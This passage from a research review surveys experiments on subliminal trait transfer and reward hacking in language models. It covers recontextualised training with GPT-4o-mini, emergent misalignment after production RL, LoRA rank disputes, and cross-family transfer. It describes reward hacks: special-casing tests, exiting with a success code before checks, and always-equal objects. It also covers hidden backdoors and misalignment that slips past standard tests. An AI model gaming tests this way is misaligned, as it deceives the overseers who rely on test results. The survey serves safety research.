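Most of the traces were less suspicious. When a reader asked for a random sample, the researchers posted ten traces and described two as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent. The borderline one included a promise that the solution would pass all the given tests, which a conscientious programmer might also write. In the terms used earlier, the data contain openly mentioned temptations and perhaps a milder habit of attending to the tests. They may also contain unreadable signals, because the instruction could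 also have affected the wording of the innocent traces.

### How honest examples can raise hacking

The effect of removing the instruction follows from the training objective. Call the encouraging instruction $h$ and the neutral prompt $n$, and let an attempt consist of a trace $z$ followed by an answer $a$. Recontextualised training minimises

$$-\log \pi(z \mid n) - \log \pi(a \mid n, z)$$

The first term makes such traces more likely when nobody has encouraged hacking, and the second makes the honest answer more likely after such a trace. Checking the answers ensures that the second term promotes honesty, but does little to change the effect of the first.

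In standard training $h$ takes the place of $n$, and the model trains on its own attempts under the prompt that produced them. Write $y$ for a whole attempt and $\nabla$ for the change in weights that would raise its probability fastest. If the researchers had not filtered the attempts, the average push at the start of training would be

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid h) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid h) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

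The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so the pushes towards different attempts cancel out. Filtering leaves a net push towards honest attempts, so hacking falls.

The model writes the attempts under an encouraging instruction, but training changes its behaviour under a neutral prompt. The loss is lowest when the model behaves under the neutral prompt as it did in its honest attempts under the instruction. Suppose that, before training, 10 per cent of its traces under the neutral prompt state an intention to pass the tests. Since 32 per cent of the training traces do, training pushes that share up towards 32 per cent.

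Whether hacking rises depends on how training changes both the share of traces that state an intention to pass the tests and the share of those in which the model then hacks. Suppose for simplicity that a model hacks only after stating this intention. If it states the intention in 10 per cent of traces and hacks in 60 per cent of those, its hack rate is 6 per cent. If training changes these figures to 25 and 40 per cent, the hack rate rises to 10 per cent. Now suppose another model starts at 80 and 75 per cent, for a hack rate of 60 per cent. If the same data lower its figures to 60 and 50 per cent, its hack rate falls to 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same data set can increase hacking in a model that rarely hacks and reduce it in one that often does.

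It is still surprising that the honest endings did not outweigh the talk of tests. One reader suggested that the model had weaker habits about how to reason than about what to answer, so a small amount of training changed its reasoning more. Another expected much longer training on the same kind of data to bring hacking down again, eventually below its original rate. Both explanations are plausible, and if the second is right, the harm comes from training only briefly on this data, and a developer with more honest examples might see less of it.

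Some readers recognised the method as prompt distillation, which developers use to make a model behave as though it had received a helpful instruction. This makes it less surprising that the model became more inclined to hack. The method is meant to train the effects of an instruction into the weights, and those effects are present even in attempts where the model did not do what the instruction encouraged.

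In inoculation prompting, developers add a statement to the training prompt that permits or requests the bad behaviour in the data, so the model is less likely to learn the behaviour as a general trait. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this can stop the resulting misalignment from appearing in standard tests, but finds that the misalignment returns when a test prompt resembles the added statement. Including reasoning traces in the training data made this return less common but did not eliminate it.

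That result partly supports the second view, because it shows that visible reasoning affects how far a bad habit spreads. But a test prompt with the same form as the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even if it meant the opposite, so these models had not learned a rule based on meaning alone.

### Other models as a check

The derivation can't show whether hacking rose because of what the traces mean. Training pulls the model towards everything that distinguishes its encouraged attempts, from talk about tests to a slight preference for one connective over another. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other OpenAI models on the traces from GPT-4o-mini. If the effect depended on hidden signals that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up, the other models should not have shown it.

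Recontextualised training raised hacking in GPT-4o. It lowered hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before training, much as in the second invented case above. But every model hacked more after recontextualised training than after standard training on the same examples. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect is "not purely subliminal". They think the models learned test-seeking reasoning without a prompt that would account for it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where they say hidden transfer may also have contributed.

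The conclusion is reasonable, though the comparison with standard training is weaker evidence than it looks. Standard training pairs an instruction to hack with an honest solution 146 times, which teaches the model to disregard such instructions. Some of the gap between the two methods may come from that lesson rather than from anything harmful in the traces. The increase in GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, because it is measured against the model before training. The larger effect in GPT-4o-mini is also ambiguous, since the two models started from different hack rates and the invented cases show that the starting rate matters.

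The check also assumes that hidden signals do not pass between different models. They usually don't, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects. That exception may not apply here because the coding problems were all of one kind. The check would also be much weaker evidence if some of these OpenAI models were derived from the same weights.

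### Objections from readers

Readers of the post raised several other explanations, and the researchers answered most of them in the comments.

One objection concerned the choice of problems. If filtering removed the problems where hacking is easy, the remaining traces would show a model that talks about hacking where hacking makes no sense, which is about the strongest sign of hack-mindedness such problems allow. Training on them might push the model towards hacking in general. The researchers replied that they had kept one honest attempt for every problem where at least one of the ten was honest. This is a good answer, because even a problem the model hacks most of the time would usually stay in the data. If a model hacks a problem 80 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that all ten are hacks is about 11 per cent. Only the problems that the model almost always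 hacks would tend to disappear.

The judge might also have missed some hacks, which would matter a great deal because a small fraction of hacking examples can be enough to teach a model to hack. The researchers had read many of the 146 examples and searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test". They found and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had passed. They had also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasons and then picks one of two pieces of code, so no judge is needed to recognise a hack. The data set was small enough for people to check by hand, but its size also limits how much one can conclude, and the researchers say they confirmed the effect only in this setting and its multiple-choice variant.

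One commenter challenged the claim that training and test conditions were identical. The problems came from the same distribution, but the training data contained no hacks, while the model was free to hack in the test. This difference does not undermine the result, but it makes the experiment more like earlier ones in which good behaviour in training failed to carry over.

The most serious gap is that the researchers did not train a model on the answers alone, with the traces deleted. Any rise in hacking that remained would have had to come from the honest code itself. Several readers asked for this test, and most who made a prediction expected the effect to disappear or nearly disappear. The researchers agreed that the test would be very informative, as would a version with rewritten reasoning. Without such tests, the evidence that the traces carry the trait is their content and the results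 from other models.

One reader also proposed removing the traces that state an intention to pass the tests. The reader gave an 80 per cent chance that this would at least halve the effect in other models, and a 60 per cent chance that it would at least halve any subliminal effect. The researchers thought that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by about 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the traces, and by about 70 per cent in the other models. These are forecasts, but they show that the researchers did not expect the visible content to explain the whole effect in GPT-4o-mini.

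### Reasons and the computations behind them

Turner's broader lesson from the experiment builds on a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not simply give a model the goal of getting more reward. On this account, two models that write the same honest function can learn different things from being rewarded for it. A model that went straight to the right formula becomes more likely to do that again, while one that first considered special-casing also becomes more likely to consider it again. Developers would then have to reward the right reasons as well as the right answers.

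The experiment used SFT, but it bears on reinforcement learning because training on the attempts that pass a filter is equivalent to one round of reinforcement learning in which an honest attempt gets a reward of 1 and a hack gets 0. But unlike recontextualisation, reinforcement learning normally trains a model under the prompt that produced the attempt. Standard training also did this in the experiment, and it reduced hacking. Azarbal and colleagues say that recontextualisation is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They worry that other kinds of training might make models reason more about hacking, and that even a perfect hack detector would not prevent this.

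One commenter argued that Turner's account conflates two claims. The first is that when a line of reasoning leads to a rewarded answer, the model becomes more likely to write that reasoning. This is almost true by definition, because training raises the probability of those words. The second is that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the words. This does not follow, because gradient descent makes whichever small change in the weights raises the words' probability fastest, and that change may strengthen a different computation. The commenter thought the experiment tested the first claim, while Turner's older essay was closer to the second.

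GPT-4o-mini might write "the first test looks wrong" because some part of its computation tracks what will satisfy the grader, or because careful programmers write such things. If training had only made the phrase more common, the model would have discussed the tests more without hacking more. It did hack more, so training also changed its behavior. But the remarks about the tests could themselves have led the model to hack, without any stronger underlying disposition to satisfy graders. Editing the model's trace before it answers would help separate these possibilities. If removing the remarks stopped the hacking, the habit would depend on what the model writes.

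Other readers doubted that the idea was new. Safety researchers had long worried that a model might earn high reward for bad reasons. But in most of those scenarios the bad reason helps the model get the reward, as when a model behaves well to pass a test. Here the thoughts about special-casing contributed nothing to the honest solution, and the model learned them anyway. This makes the finding more relevant to training on traces, where much of the text contributes nothing to the answer.

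However, the content of a text does not always show what a model will learn from it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, where it could hack by copying the expected outputs or ending the program before the tests ran. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment that followed from learning to hack. This explicit text about hacking influenced the model's later conduct less than a simple form of the second view would predict.

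### Hack-free data from production training

Recontextualised training on 146 examples is an artificial case, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a related result in a setting much closer to ordinary development. Anthropic's researchers gave a model knowledge of certain hacks, in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from the company's own training. One hack ends the test program with a success code before it checks anything. Another replaces the result with an object that registers as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Models that learned these hacks also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to coding.

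MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained only on episodes in which the model had not hacked, and the misalignment persisted. They left open whether hidden signals or leftover reasoning about hacks caused it.

Both explanations fit Anthropic's result. A model that has learned to hack will probably still consider hacking in many episodes where it solves the problem, and a filter for completed hacks would leave those thoughts in the data, as it did with GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini got its trait from an instruction, whereas reinforcement learning had changed the weights of Anthropic's model, as the one-step theorem assumes. If the student and teacher started from the same weights, hidden transfer has a stronger theoretical basis in Anthropic's case than in the study by Azarbal and colleagues, and the persistence of the misalignment can't be counted as evidence for the readable view alone.

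The wider misalignment is difficult to reproduce reliably. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the main experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, though not in every run. Misalignment was uneven. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about the hacks from documents reached an overall misalignment score of 12.8 per cent, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one evaluation. It scored between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent on the others. Golechha and colleagues did not repeat the test with filtered data.

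In some runs, Golechha and colleagues added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original token probabilities. With a penalty of 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still learned to hack, but its traces often described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, its traces discussed the hack openly, and it showed more misalignment elsewhere. They suggest that a model that hacks without reasoning about it may have memorised a trick and learned little else.

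A model that generalises from the reasons it writes down should show this pattern. But the penalty also limits every other change in the model, including any towards misalignment, so it could have produced the difference by itself. In the runs with the worst behaviour, the smaller Olmo model's overall scores also lacked the pattern, at 4.0 per cent without the penalty and 4.3 per cent with it. A cleaner test would apply the same penalty to every model and vary only whether the trace mentions the hack.

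## The case that the effect is fragile and narrow

Sceptics accept that traits can pass through unrelated data in the laboratory. They doubt that this finding generalises well to ordinary training, because whether the effect appears depends on the fine-tuning method, the model, the trait and the wording of the prompt. If transfer needs an unlikely combination of all four, a developer who trains on another model's reasoning will rarely produce it by accident.

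### The dispute about LoRA

Nief and colleagues take this view furthest. In the number-list test described earlier, they kept the learning rate fixed and varied the rank of the LoRA adapter between 1 and 512. Transfer rose with rank and then fell. Students of the teacher that preferred cats named them in 10.7 per cent of answers at rank 2, 39.0 per cent at rank 8 and 1.4 per cent at rank 128, compared with 9.5 per cent for the untrained model. The preference for eagles peaked at 71.9 per cent at rank 128, and the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When they trained students with full fine-tuning instead, the effect disappeared.

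A student model can match its teacher's numbers by memorising which ones are common or by acquiring the preference that made them common. Nief and colleagues suggest that the student acquires the preference only when it is trained with an adapter of a suitable size. If so, a developer who trains all the weights would run little risk of passing on the preference.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026), attributes the rise and fall in transfer across ranks to the learning rate. The LoRA update $BA$ is a sum of $r$ simple terms, and Nief and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, so the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ is always 1 and doesn't compensate for differences in rank. A rank-2 adapter sums far fewer terms than a rank-64 adapter, so it needs a higher learning rate to change the model as much. The forum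 experiments reproduced the rise and fall at the single learning rate that Nief and colleagues used, but it disappeared when each rank was trained at its best learning rate, and the lowest ranks then transferred the preference most strongly.

Full fine-tuning also needed more data. It failed at every learning rate on 10,000 examples but worked on much larger sets. In a later paper by the same team, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. The fully fine-tuned student named cats 3 per cent of the time, and the rank-1 student 87 per cent. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. With a million, a preference for owls reached 86 per cent, and a preference for dogs appeared only at that size.

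Repeating the same lists did not make up for having fewer distinct ones. High-rank students that saw the same 10,000 lists 40 times still fell short of students that saw 25,800 lists twice. Plain gradient descent also worked with 100,000 distinct lists but failed with 10,000 repeated 30 times, which may be another reason some earlier tests of plain gradient descent found no effect.

Feng and colleagues think this happens because a preference is a simple change to a model. Memorising thousands of separate lists takes many small adjustments, and more with each new list, whereas a slight lean towards cats improves the prediction of every list at once. Anything that makes memorising harder, such as a low adapter rank, a larger data set or a penalty on large weights, should therefore favour the preference. The clearest confirmation comes from the penalty. At rank 128, students trained on 10,000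 lists never named cats without it, but named them 78 per cent of the time when a penalty shrank the adapter's weights after every step.

Traits that need a more complicated change may behave differently. The team also tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger: the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students picked this up best with adapters of rank 3 to 8, and did not pick it up with full fine-tuning at any learning rate. In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's preferences between existing answers. The forum post reported that transfer in this experiment increased with rank, but the later paper reports more transfer with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning. Sceptics can fairly cite such reversals within one team's work.

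The two groups contradict each other on whether transfer peaks at middle ranks and on whether it requires LoRA. The later evidence is better on both points because that team reproduced the earlier result and then identified the setting that caused it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds support from a different model. Qwen3-VL students trained on 100,000 number lists became on average about 48 times as likely to give the teacher's favourite as an answer at rank 8, and still about 31 times as likely at rank 256. The two groups agree that full fine-tuning on 10,000 number lists produces no measurable transfer. Their results on prompts don't conflict either, because Feng and colleagues ran all their tests under the system prompt used in training.

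For each rank, they report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, which makes the effect look stronger than it would at the rate a developer would pick, the one that gives the best model. When they instead chose the rate at which the model best predicted unseen number lists, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. Developers who tune sensibly for an ordinary purpose may therefore avoid some transfer by luck.

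Sampling answers, the usual measure, can also miss transfer. In one fully fine-tuned run described in the forum post, sampled answers showed almost no cats for the first thousand steps, while the probability the model gave to "cat" rose steadily. The sampling software discarded unlikely tokens, so the preference didn't show up in the answers until that probability crossed a threshold. Some experiments that report no transfer may have stopped or measured too early.

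### The same prompt in training and in testing

The stronger part of the sceptical case concerns context. Chat models usually begin each conversation with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not see. Qwen's default one tells the model that it is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, and a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues trained students under this prompt, under the same prompt with ChatGPT and OpenAI as the names, and under an empty one, then tested each student under all three. These are the rates at which students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves, at rank 32:

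| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves almost every time under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's own prompt. The other two students named wolves 19 or 20 per cent of the time under the ChatGPT prompt, but this is probably not transfer. Their rates were nearly the same despite different training, which suggests that the prompt itself makes the model more likely to name wolves.

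Using the same prompt in training and testing did not guarantee transfer. Under the ChatGPT prompt, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in at most 1.3 per cent of answers. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" roughly doubled the best result for owls, from 21.4 to 41.9 per cent, but eliminated the preference for cats. The one-step theorem does not predict which prompts will bring out a trait.

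Nief and colleagues then switched the trained adapter on and off at individual tokens while the student read its prompt, to find where the trait takes effect. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little. The prompt's wording mattered more than its position. Students trained with the Qwen prompt in its usual place also named owls when the same words appeared at the start of the user's message. At rank 128, they named owls more often with the words there (57.9 per cent) than with the prompt in its usual place (13.5 per cent).

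Even with an empty system prompt, training and testing share the markers that the chat format puts around each message. The effect then concentrates on those markers, and it disappears when training and testing use no chat format. The effect is also weak with an empty prompt. The best result for wolves was 19.9 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for students trained under the other prompts.

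### Other models, traits and tasks

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently tested how far the original findings extend in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B. They told each teacher model to love one of ten animals, or a particular actor or politician, and then had it continue either lists of numbers or the opening moves of chess games. They trained one student on this data and a control student on data from the same model without the instruction to love something.

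The results varied most between models. Qwen showed the largest effect and Gemma a smaller one, while Ministral showed almost none for any kind of trait on either task. For at least three of the ten animals (elephants, dogs and tigers), the Qwen student of a teacher that loved the animal named it less often than the control student did. The paper charts the individual traits but doesn't give a total. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. In Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers, and the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 per cent. Traits transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers, especially in Qwen.

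Van der Weijden and colleagues also shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then one, expecting this to leave less room for a hidden signal. Transfer grew stronger for every animal except the panda. They suggest that a smaller set of possible numbers concentrates the signal.

Training Qwen on numbers from a teacher that favoured one animal changed the form of its answers as well as its favourite. Clean one-word answers fell from about 99 per cent to about 50, and the rest included replies that expressed the preference in some other form. Counting animal names can therefore mismeasure the preference in such students. Feng and colleagues describe a related problem, in which many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mention the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

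Van der Weijden and colleagues think Ministral's resistance may mean the problem is avoidable. That is possible, but they used the same adapter rank and learning rate for all three models, and the dispute about LoRA shows that an unsuitable learning rate can hide transfer completely. They also generated only one data set per trait and repeated only the training, so they understate how much results vary by chance.

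*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* gives another reason not to conclude from a failed transfer that the data carries no signal of the trait. Its method searches for the written instruction that would best explain a data set, and it recovered instructions naming the teacher's trait even from data that had no effect on the student. Some of these students acquired the trait once the researchers added meaningless tokens to the system prompt, so the usual form of training had missed a signal that was in the data.

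The list of traits that can transfer has also grown. Feng and colleagues used rank 1 and a higher learning rate to transfer a preference for kangaroos, which had failed in the original work. Preferences for frogs and rabbits also transferred, though only within a narrow range of learning rates, and a preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) tested a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. This preference transferred in seven of eight models, but the shift was as small as 0.2 percentage points in some and never much above 10.

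*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can pick up a skill their teacher has learned, not just its preferences. The teacher had been trained to count letters, and its student was trained on unrelated data. The student counted correctly 44.1 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent for the model without this training and 29.8 per cent for that model when given the best instruction the researchers could write. This is evidence against the claim that the channel carries only simple preferences, although skill at counting letters is far from a disposition to mislead or cheat.

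Published results may also overstate how easily traits pass. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* (2026), another forum post, calls the effect very brittle and warns that experimenters are tempted to concentrate on the traits that worked. One of its examples comes from the original study, where GPT-4.1 nano acquired a preference for sequoias from numbers but not from code. The post proposes choosing a batch of traits in advance and testing every student for every trait. If $y_{ij}$ is the rise in trait $j$ in the student whose teacher had trait $i$, the results fit the equation

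$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\, d_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ allows for a student that scores high on everything, $b_j$ for a trait that rises in every student, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for noise. The term $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the student's trait and its teacher's are the same and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures transfer of the teacher's own trait. In a trial with three traits in a small model, $\gamma$ was 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. Failed traits remain in the average, which is the main attraction of the method.

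### Transfer to similar traits

The shift towards red in the student of the vermilion-loving teacher fits a wider pattern. Zhao and Zhong sorted their 30 traits of each kind into six groups, such as regions for cities and hues for colours. They compared how much a student's log-probabilities rose for other traits in the same group as its teacher's favourite and for traits in other groups. Traits in the same group gained more in all 30 combinations of model, trait type, data and training method. In 56 per cent of cases, at least one of them gained more than the favourite itself.

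This pattern develops during training. Early on, students of different teachers change in much the same way. The untrained Qwen model answered "blue" 88.5 per cent of the time when choosing among the 30 colours, and after 43 steps "blue" had become less likely for students of 29 of the 30 teachers. The students diverge later. In the vermilion case, the four reddish answers gained about equally until step 50. After that, red and scarlet pulled ahead, and vermilion fell back almost to the control's level.

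Some reported failures may thus be near misses. Nief and colleagues report that students of a wolf-loving teacher often chose the wolverine, and those of a dragonfly-loving teacher often liked bees. They also found almost no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Zhao and Zhong found the same grouping there as in other models. But Zhao and Zhong measured probabilities rather than sampled answers, and their settings gave the adapter a larger effect on the model.

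Sceptics can still object that such transfer is imprecise, because the student shifts towards a group of related traits and may never acquire the one its teacher had. None of the 30 combinations involved misalignment. If harmful traits transfer in the same way, testing a student only for its teacher's harmful trait could miss a related one.

### A reasoning model in use

Sceptics infer from the prompt experiments that an inherited trait would do little harm, because it appears only when the test resembles the training. A preference that vanishes when one name in the system prompt changes is not a disposition in the sense used here. The risk of harm still depends on how often people use the model in contexts that resemble its training.

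In a reasoning model, the trait may return all the time. Such a model usually writes a trace before it answers, between the same tags and in much the same style as the traces it learned from. The adapter experiments suggest that a student attaches the trait to tokens that all its training examples share. If a developer trains on traces under many different system prompts, the examples mainly share the chat markers and the form of the trace, and both are present whenever the model reasons. This is an inference, but it fits the earlier result that students trained on traces named the teacher's animal more often when asked to reason step by step. The weak effect with an empty system prompt is evidence against it, since formatting alone may provide too little context to bring out much of a trait.

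Changing the subject seems to matter less than changing the prompt. Feng and colleagues asked students for short stories and for advice on topics like budgeting and forming habits. With enough training data, the students mentioned the teacher's animal there too, though the requests weren't about animals. These tests used the same system prompt as training, so they show how widely a trait can spread within a familiar context.

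Dependence on context also makes a bad trait harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20 per cent of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to their general questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its replies were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was insecure code. Less than 0.4 per cent of answers were misaligned in the standard test, against 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for answers in a format borrowed from programming. These training sets contained openly harmful examples, so they are not evidence that data can carry a trait its text never states. They do show that a model can pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers when the context resembles its training data. A test that asks for short answers could likewise miss a trait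 that appears only when the model reasons.

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from lists of numbers, and the effect could be more or less fragile in reasoning traces. A trace has many more tokens than a list of ten numbers, so a teacher's preferences have more chances to affect it. But the problem being solved determines many of those tokens, whereas a teacher asked for arbitrary numbers can choose almost anything. Full fine-tuning needed between half a million and a million number lists to pass on an animal preference, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning set of roughly 800,000 examples is in that range. Without a similar experiment on traces, nobody can say whether a set of that size would be far too small to transmit a trait or far larger than necessary.

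## Do traits cross between model families?

If something other than the meaning of the text carries a trait, the trait should rarely reach a student from a different model family, because the one-step theorem gives no reason to expect a student to move towards a teacher whose weights differ from its own. But a capable model from any family can learn a habit that shows in the text, such as writing terse plans or thinking about the tests first.

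Transfer between families is therefore a useful but imperfect test. Different families learn from much of the same web text, so they may share faint word associations that might carry a trait without a person being able to notice it in the text. Some families are also more closely related than others. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have separate weights but the same maker and nearly the same token vocabulary, while Qwen and IBM's Granite have different makers and different vocabularies.

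### Number lists

Blank and colleagues ran the number test between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B in both directions. Each student trained on filtered numbers from the other model's teacher, and the researchers then sampled 5,000 answers about its favourite animal:

| Animal | Qwen, untrained | Qwen student of OLMo teacher | OLMo, untrained | OLMo student of Qwen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
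| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

Four of the six rates fell, and the other two rose by at most 1.3 points. The table compares students only with models that had no training on numbers, so the small rises and the larger falls may both be side effects of training on numbers. By contrast, when Qwen2.5-7B was both teacher and student, its rate for cats rose from 2.0 per cent to an average of 67.7 per cent over six runs. The cat preference did not transfer to four other sizes of Qwen2.5 either, although they have the same maker. Training on numbers from the Qwen2.5-7B teacher changed their rates for cats by between −3.7 and +0.7 points.

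Blank and colleagues explain the failure by proposing that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's internal activations. On their account, the instruction changes the output in two ways. It adds talk of cats, which any model can pick up, and it shifts unrelated choices, such as the next number, in a way specific to that model. The filter removes the talk of cats and leaves only the shifts, which models from another family cannot pick up.

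To check this, they steered each model with its own direction for a trait and measured whether this improved its predictions of biased text. It did when the same model had written the text. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as the explanation implies, but it also gave no help with Qwen's unfiltered prose, which expressed the trait openly. This fits the explanation poorly, because OLMo should understand such prose as well as Qwen does. For two versions of OLMo 3 with a common ancestor, one of them trained to reason at length, each version's directions did help it predict the other's prose and, to a lesser extent, the other's numbers.

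### How much ancestry is enough

Tang and colleagues investigated how much two models must have in common for a trait to pass between them. A language model begins as random numbers, and pretraining on a large body of text turns these into a working model. The one-step theorem does not cover two models that shared only their initial random numbers, because pretraining has since changed them in different ways.

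The researchers used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, that other groups had trained in several versions, and retrained a few themselves. Some versions began from the same random weights, and some saw the same pretraining data. For Pythia this means the same text in the same order, since every version read the same text. For OLMo it means the same body of text. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain among those students in percentage points:

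| What teacher and student share | Pythia, share | Pythia, gain | OLMo, share | OLMo, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Only the random starting weights | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Only the pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Sharing the finished model matters far more for trait transfer than anything else. In Pythia, sharing random starting weights had the next largest effect, which fits the theory that transfer depends on shared weights. In OLMo, sharing training text had a slightly larger effect than sharing random starting weights, which fits the idea that models learn shared associations from their training text. But the OLMo differences are small, and even pairs that shared neither the text nor the starting weights did about as well as the rest.

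Number lists also carried a preference between the two families, despite their different architectures, but only weakly. In those runs, 774 students (14 per cent) beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. Their median gain was 2.5 points and the maximum was 18.9. That median covers only the students that beat every control, so the typical gain across all students was smaller. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that had also damaged the student's command of language.

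This does not necessarily contradict the failure to transfer traits between Qwen and OLMo. An effect of two or three points that appears in one run out of seven is easy to miss when testing three animals and sampling answers, whereas Tang and colleagues measured the probabilities directly in thousands of runs. Feng and colleagues also report weak transfer between different base models.

A trait may fail to transfer because of the student rather than the data. Tang and colleagues paired versions of Pythia-160M saved at different points in pretraining. Teachers made from the version at step 85,000 gave later versions a stronger preference than they gave students made from that same version. That version could transmit a preference but was poor at acquiring one. Swapping which model was the teacher and which was the student could also change the result greatly, even when both had the same size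 and architecture. A failed transfer in one direction between one pair of models therefore doesn't show that the numbers carry no signal.

Some of the signal in the number lists is simply how often certain numbers appear. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher began a list with each number. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw that followed those frequencies. The new lists preserved these frequencies but not the order of the teacher's numbers. Pythia students trained on them still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference that the real lists produced, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36 per cent. The teacher and student were the same model in these tests, so the results do not show that frequencies carry a preference between families. But any student can learn frequencies, and if two families happen to weakly associate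 the same numbers with the same animal, the preference could cross between them.

In on-policy distillation, which gave the clearest contrast, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student's text did not mention bears, but the teacher's scores included its raised probability for the word "bear", so the signal was hardly hidden. In a variant that compared only the teacher's most likely tokens, the researchers removed animal names from the comparison. Almost none of the preference then passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, but some still passed when teacher and student were the same model. Without the openly related words, the preference mostly needed shared weights to pass.

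### Prose between families

A student from another family can learn more from ordinary prose. The exception mentioned earlier, by Draganov and colleagues, used answers to everyday instructions. The teacher had a preference for, say, the United Kingdom, and a language model that knew the target removed every answer in which it saw even a subtle sign of that preference. The preference still crossed between families. But as Feng and colleagues report, later investigators found that people and language models could often spot traces of the preference in the filtered answers, and two groups attribute the crossing to those traces.

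A teacher can also pass a trait to a student built on the same model through text that contradicts the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a teacher that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased existing text. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The experiments covered only teachers and students built on the same model. How far the threat reaches depends, according to the paper, on the open question of whether traits also transfer between families.

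Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested that question with reasoning and a trait closer to conduct than a favourite animal. (This is a different Tang from the lead author of the Pythia study.) They made harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of both Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which is from the French company Mistral. They trained the versions on 22 unfinished sentences, each with two possible endings. One sentence is about a change that carries a two per cent chance of injury. In the harm-avoiding ending, the change is held back until the risk is gone, while in the harm-accepting ending, two per cent is considered low enough. During training, the researchers pushed the model's internal activations towards the ending opposite to the one being taught, so that it had to learn a preference strong enough to resist the push.

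Both versions, the untouched model, and a control version trained on sentences about neutral matters such as units and dates then answered science and mathematics questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that all four versions answered correctly at least once, and took the first correct response from each version except the control. The three resulting data sets cover the same questions and contain only correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals.

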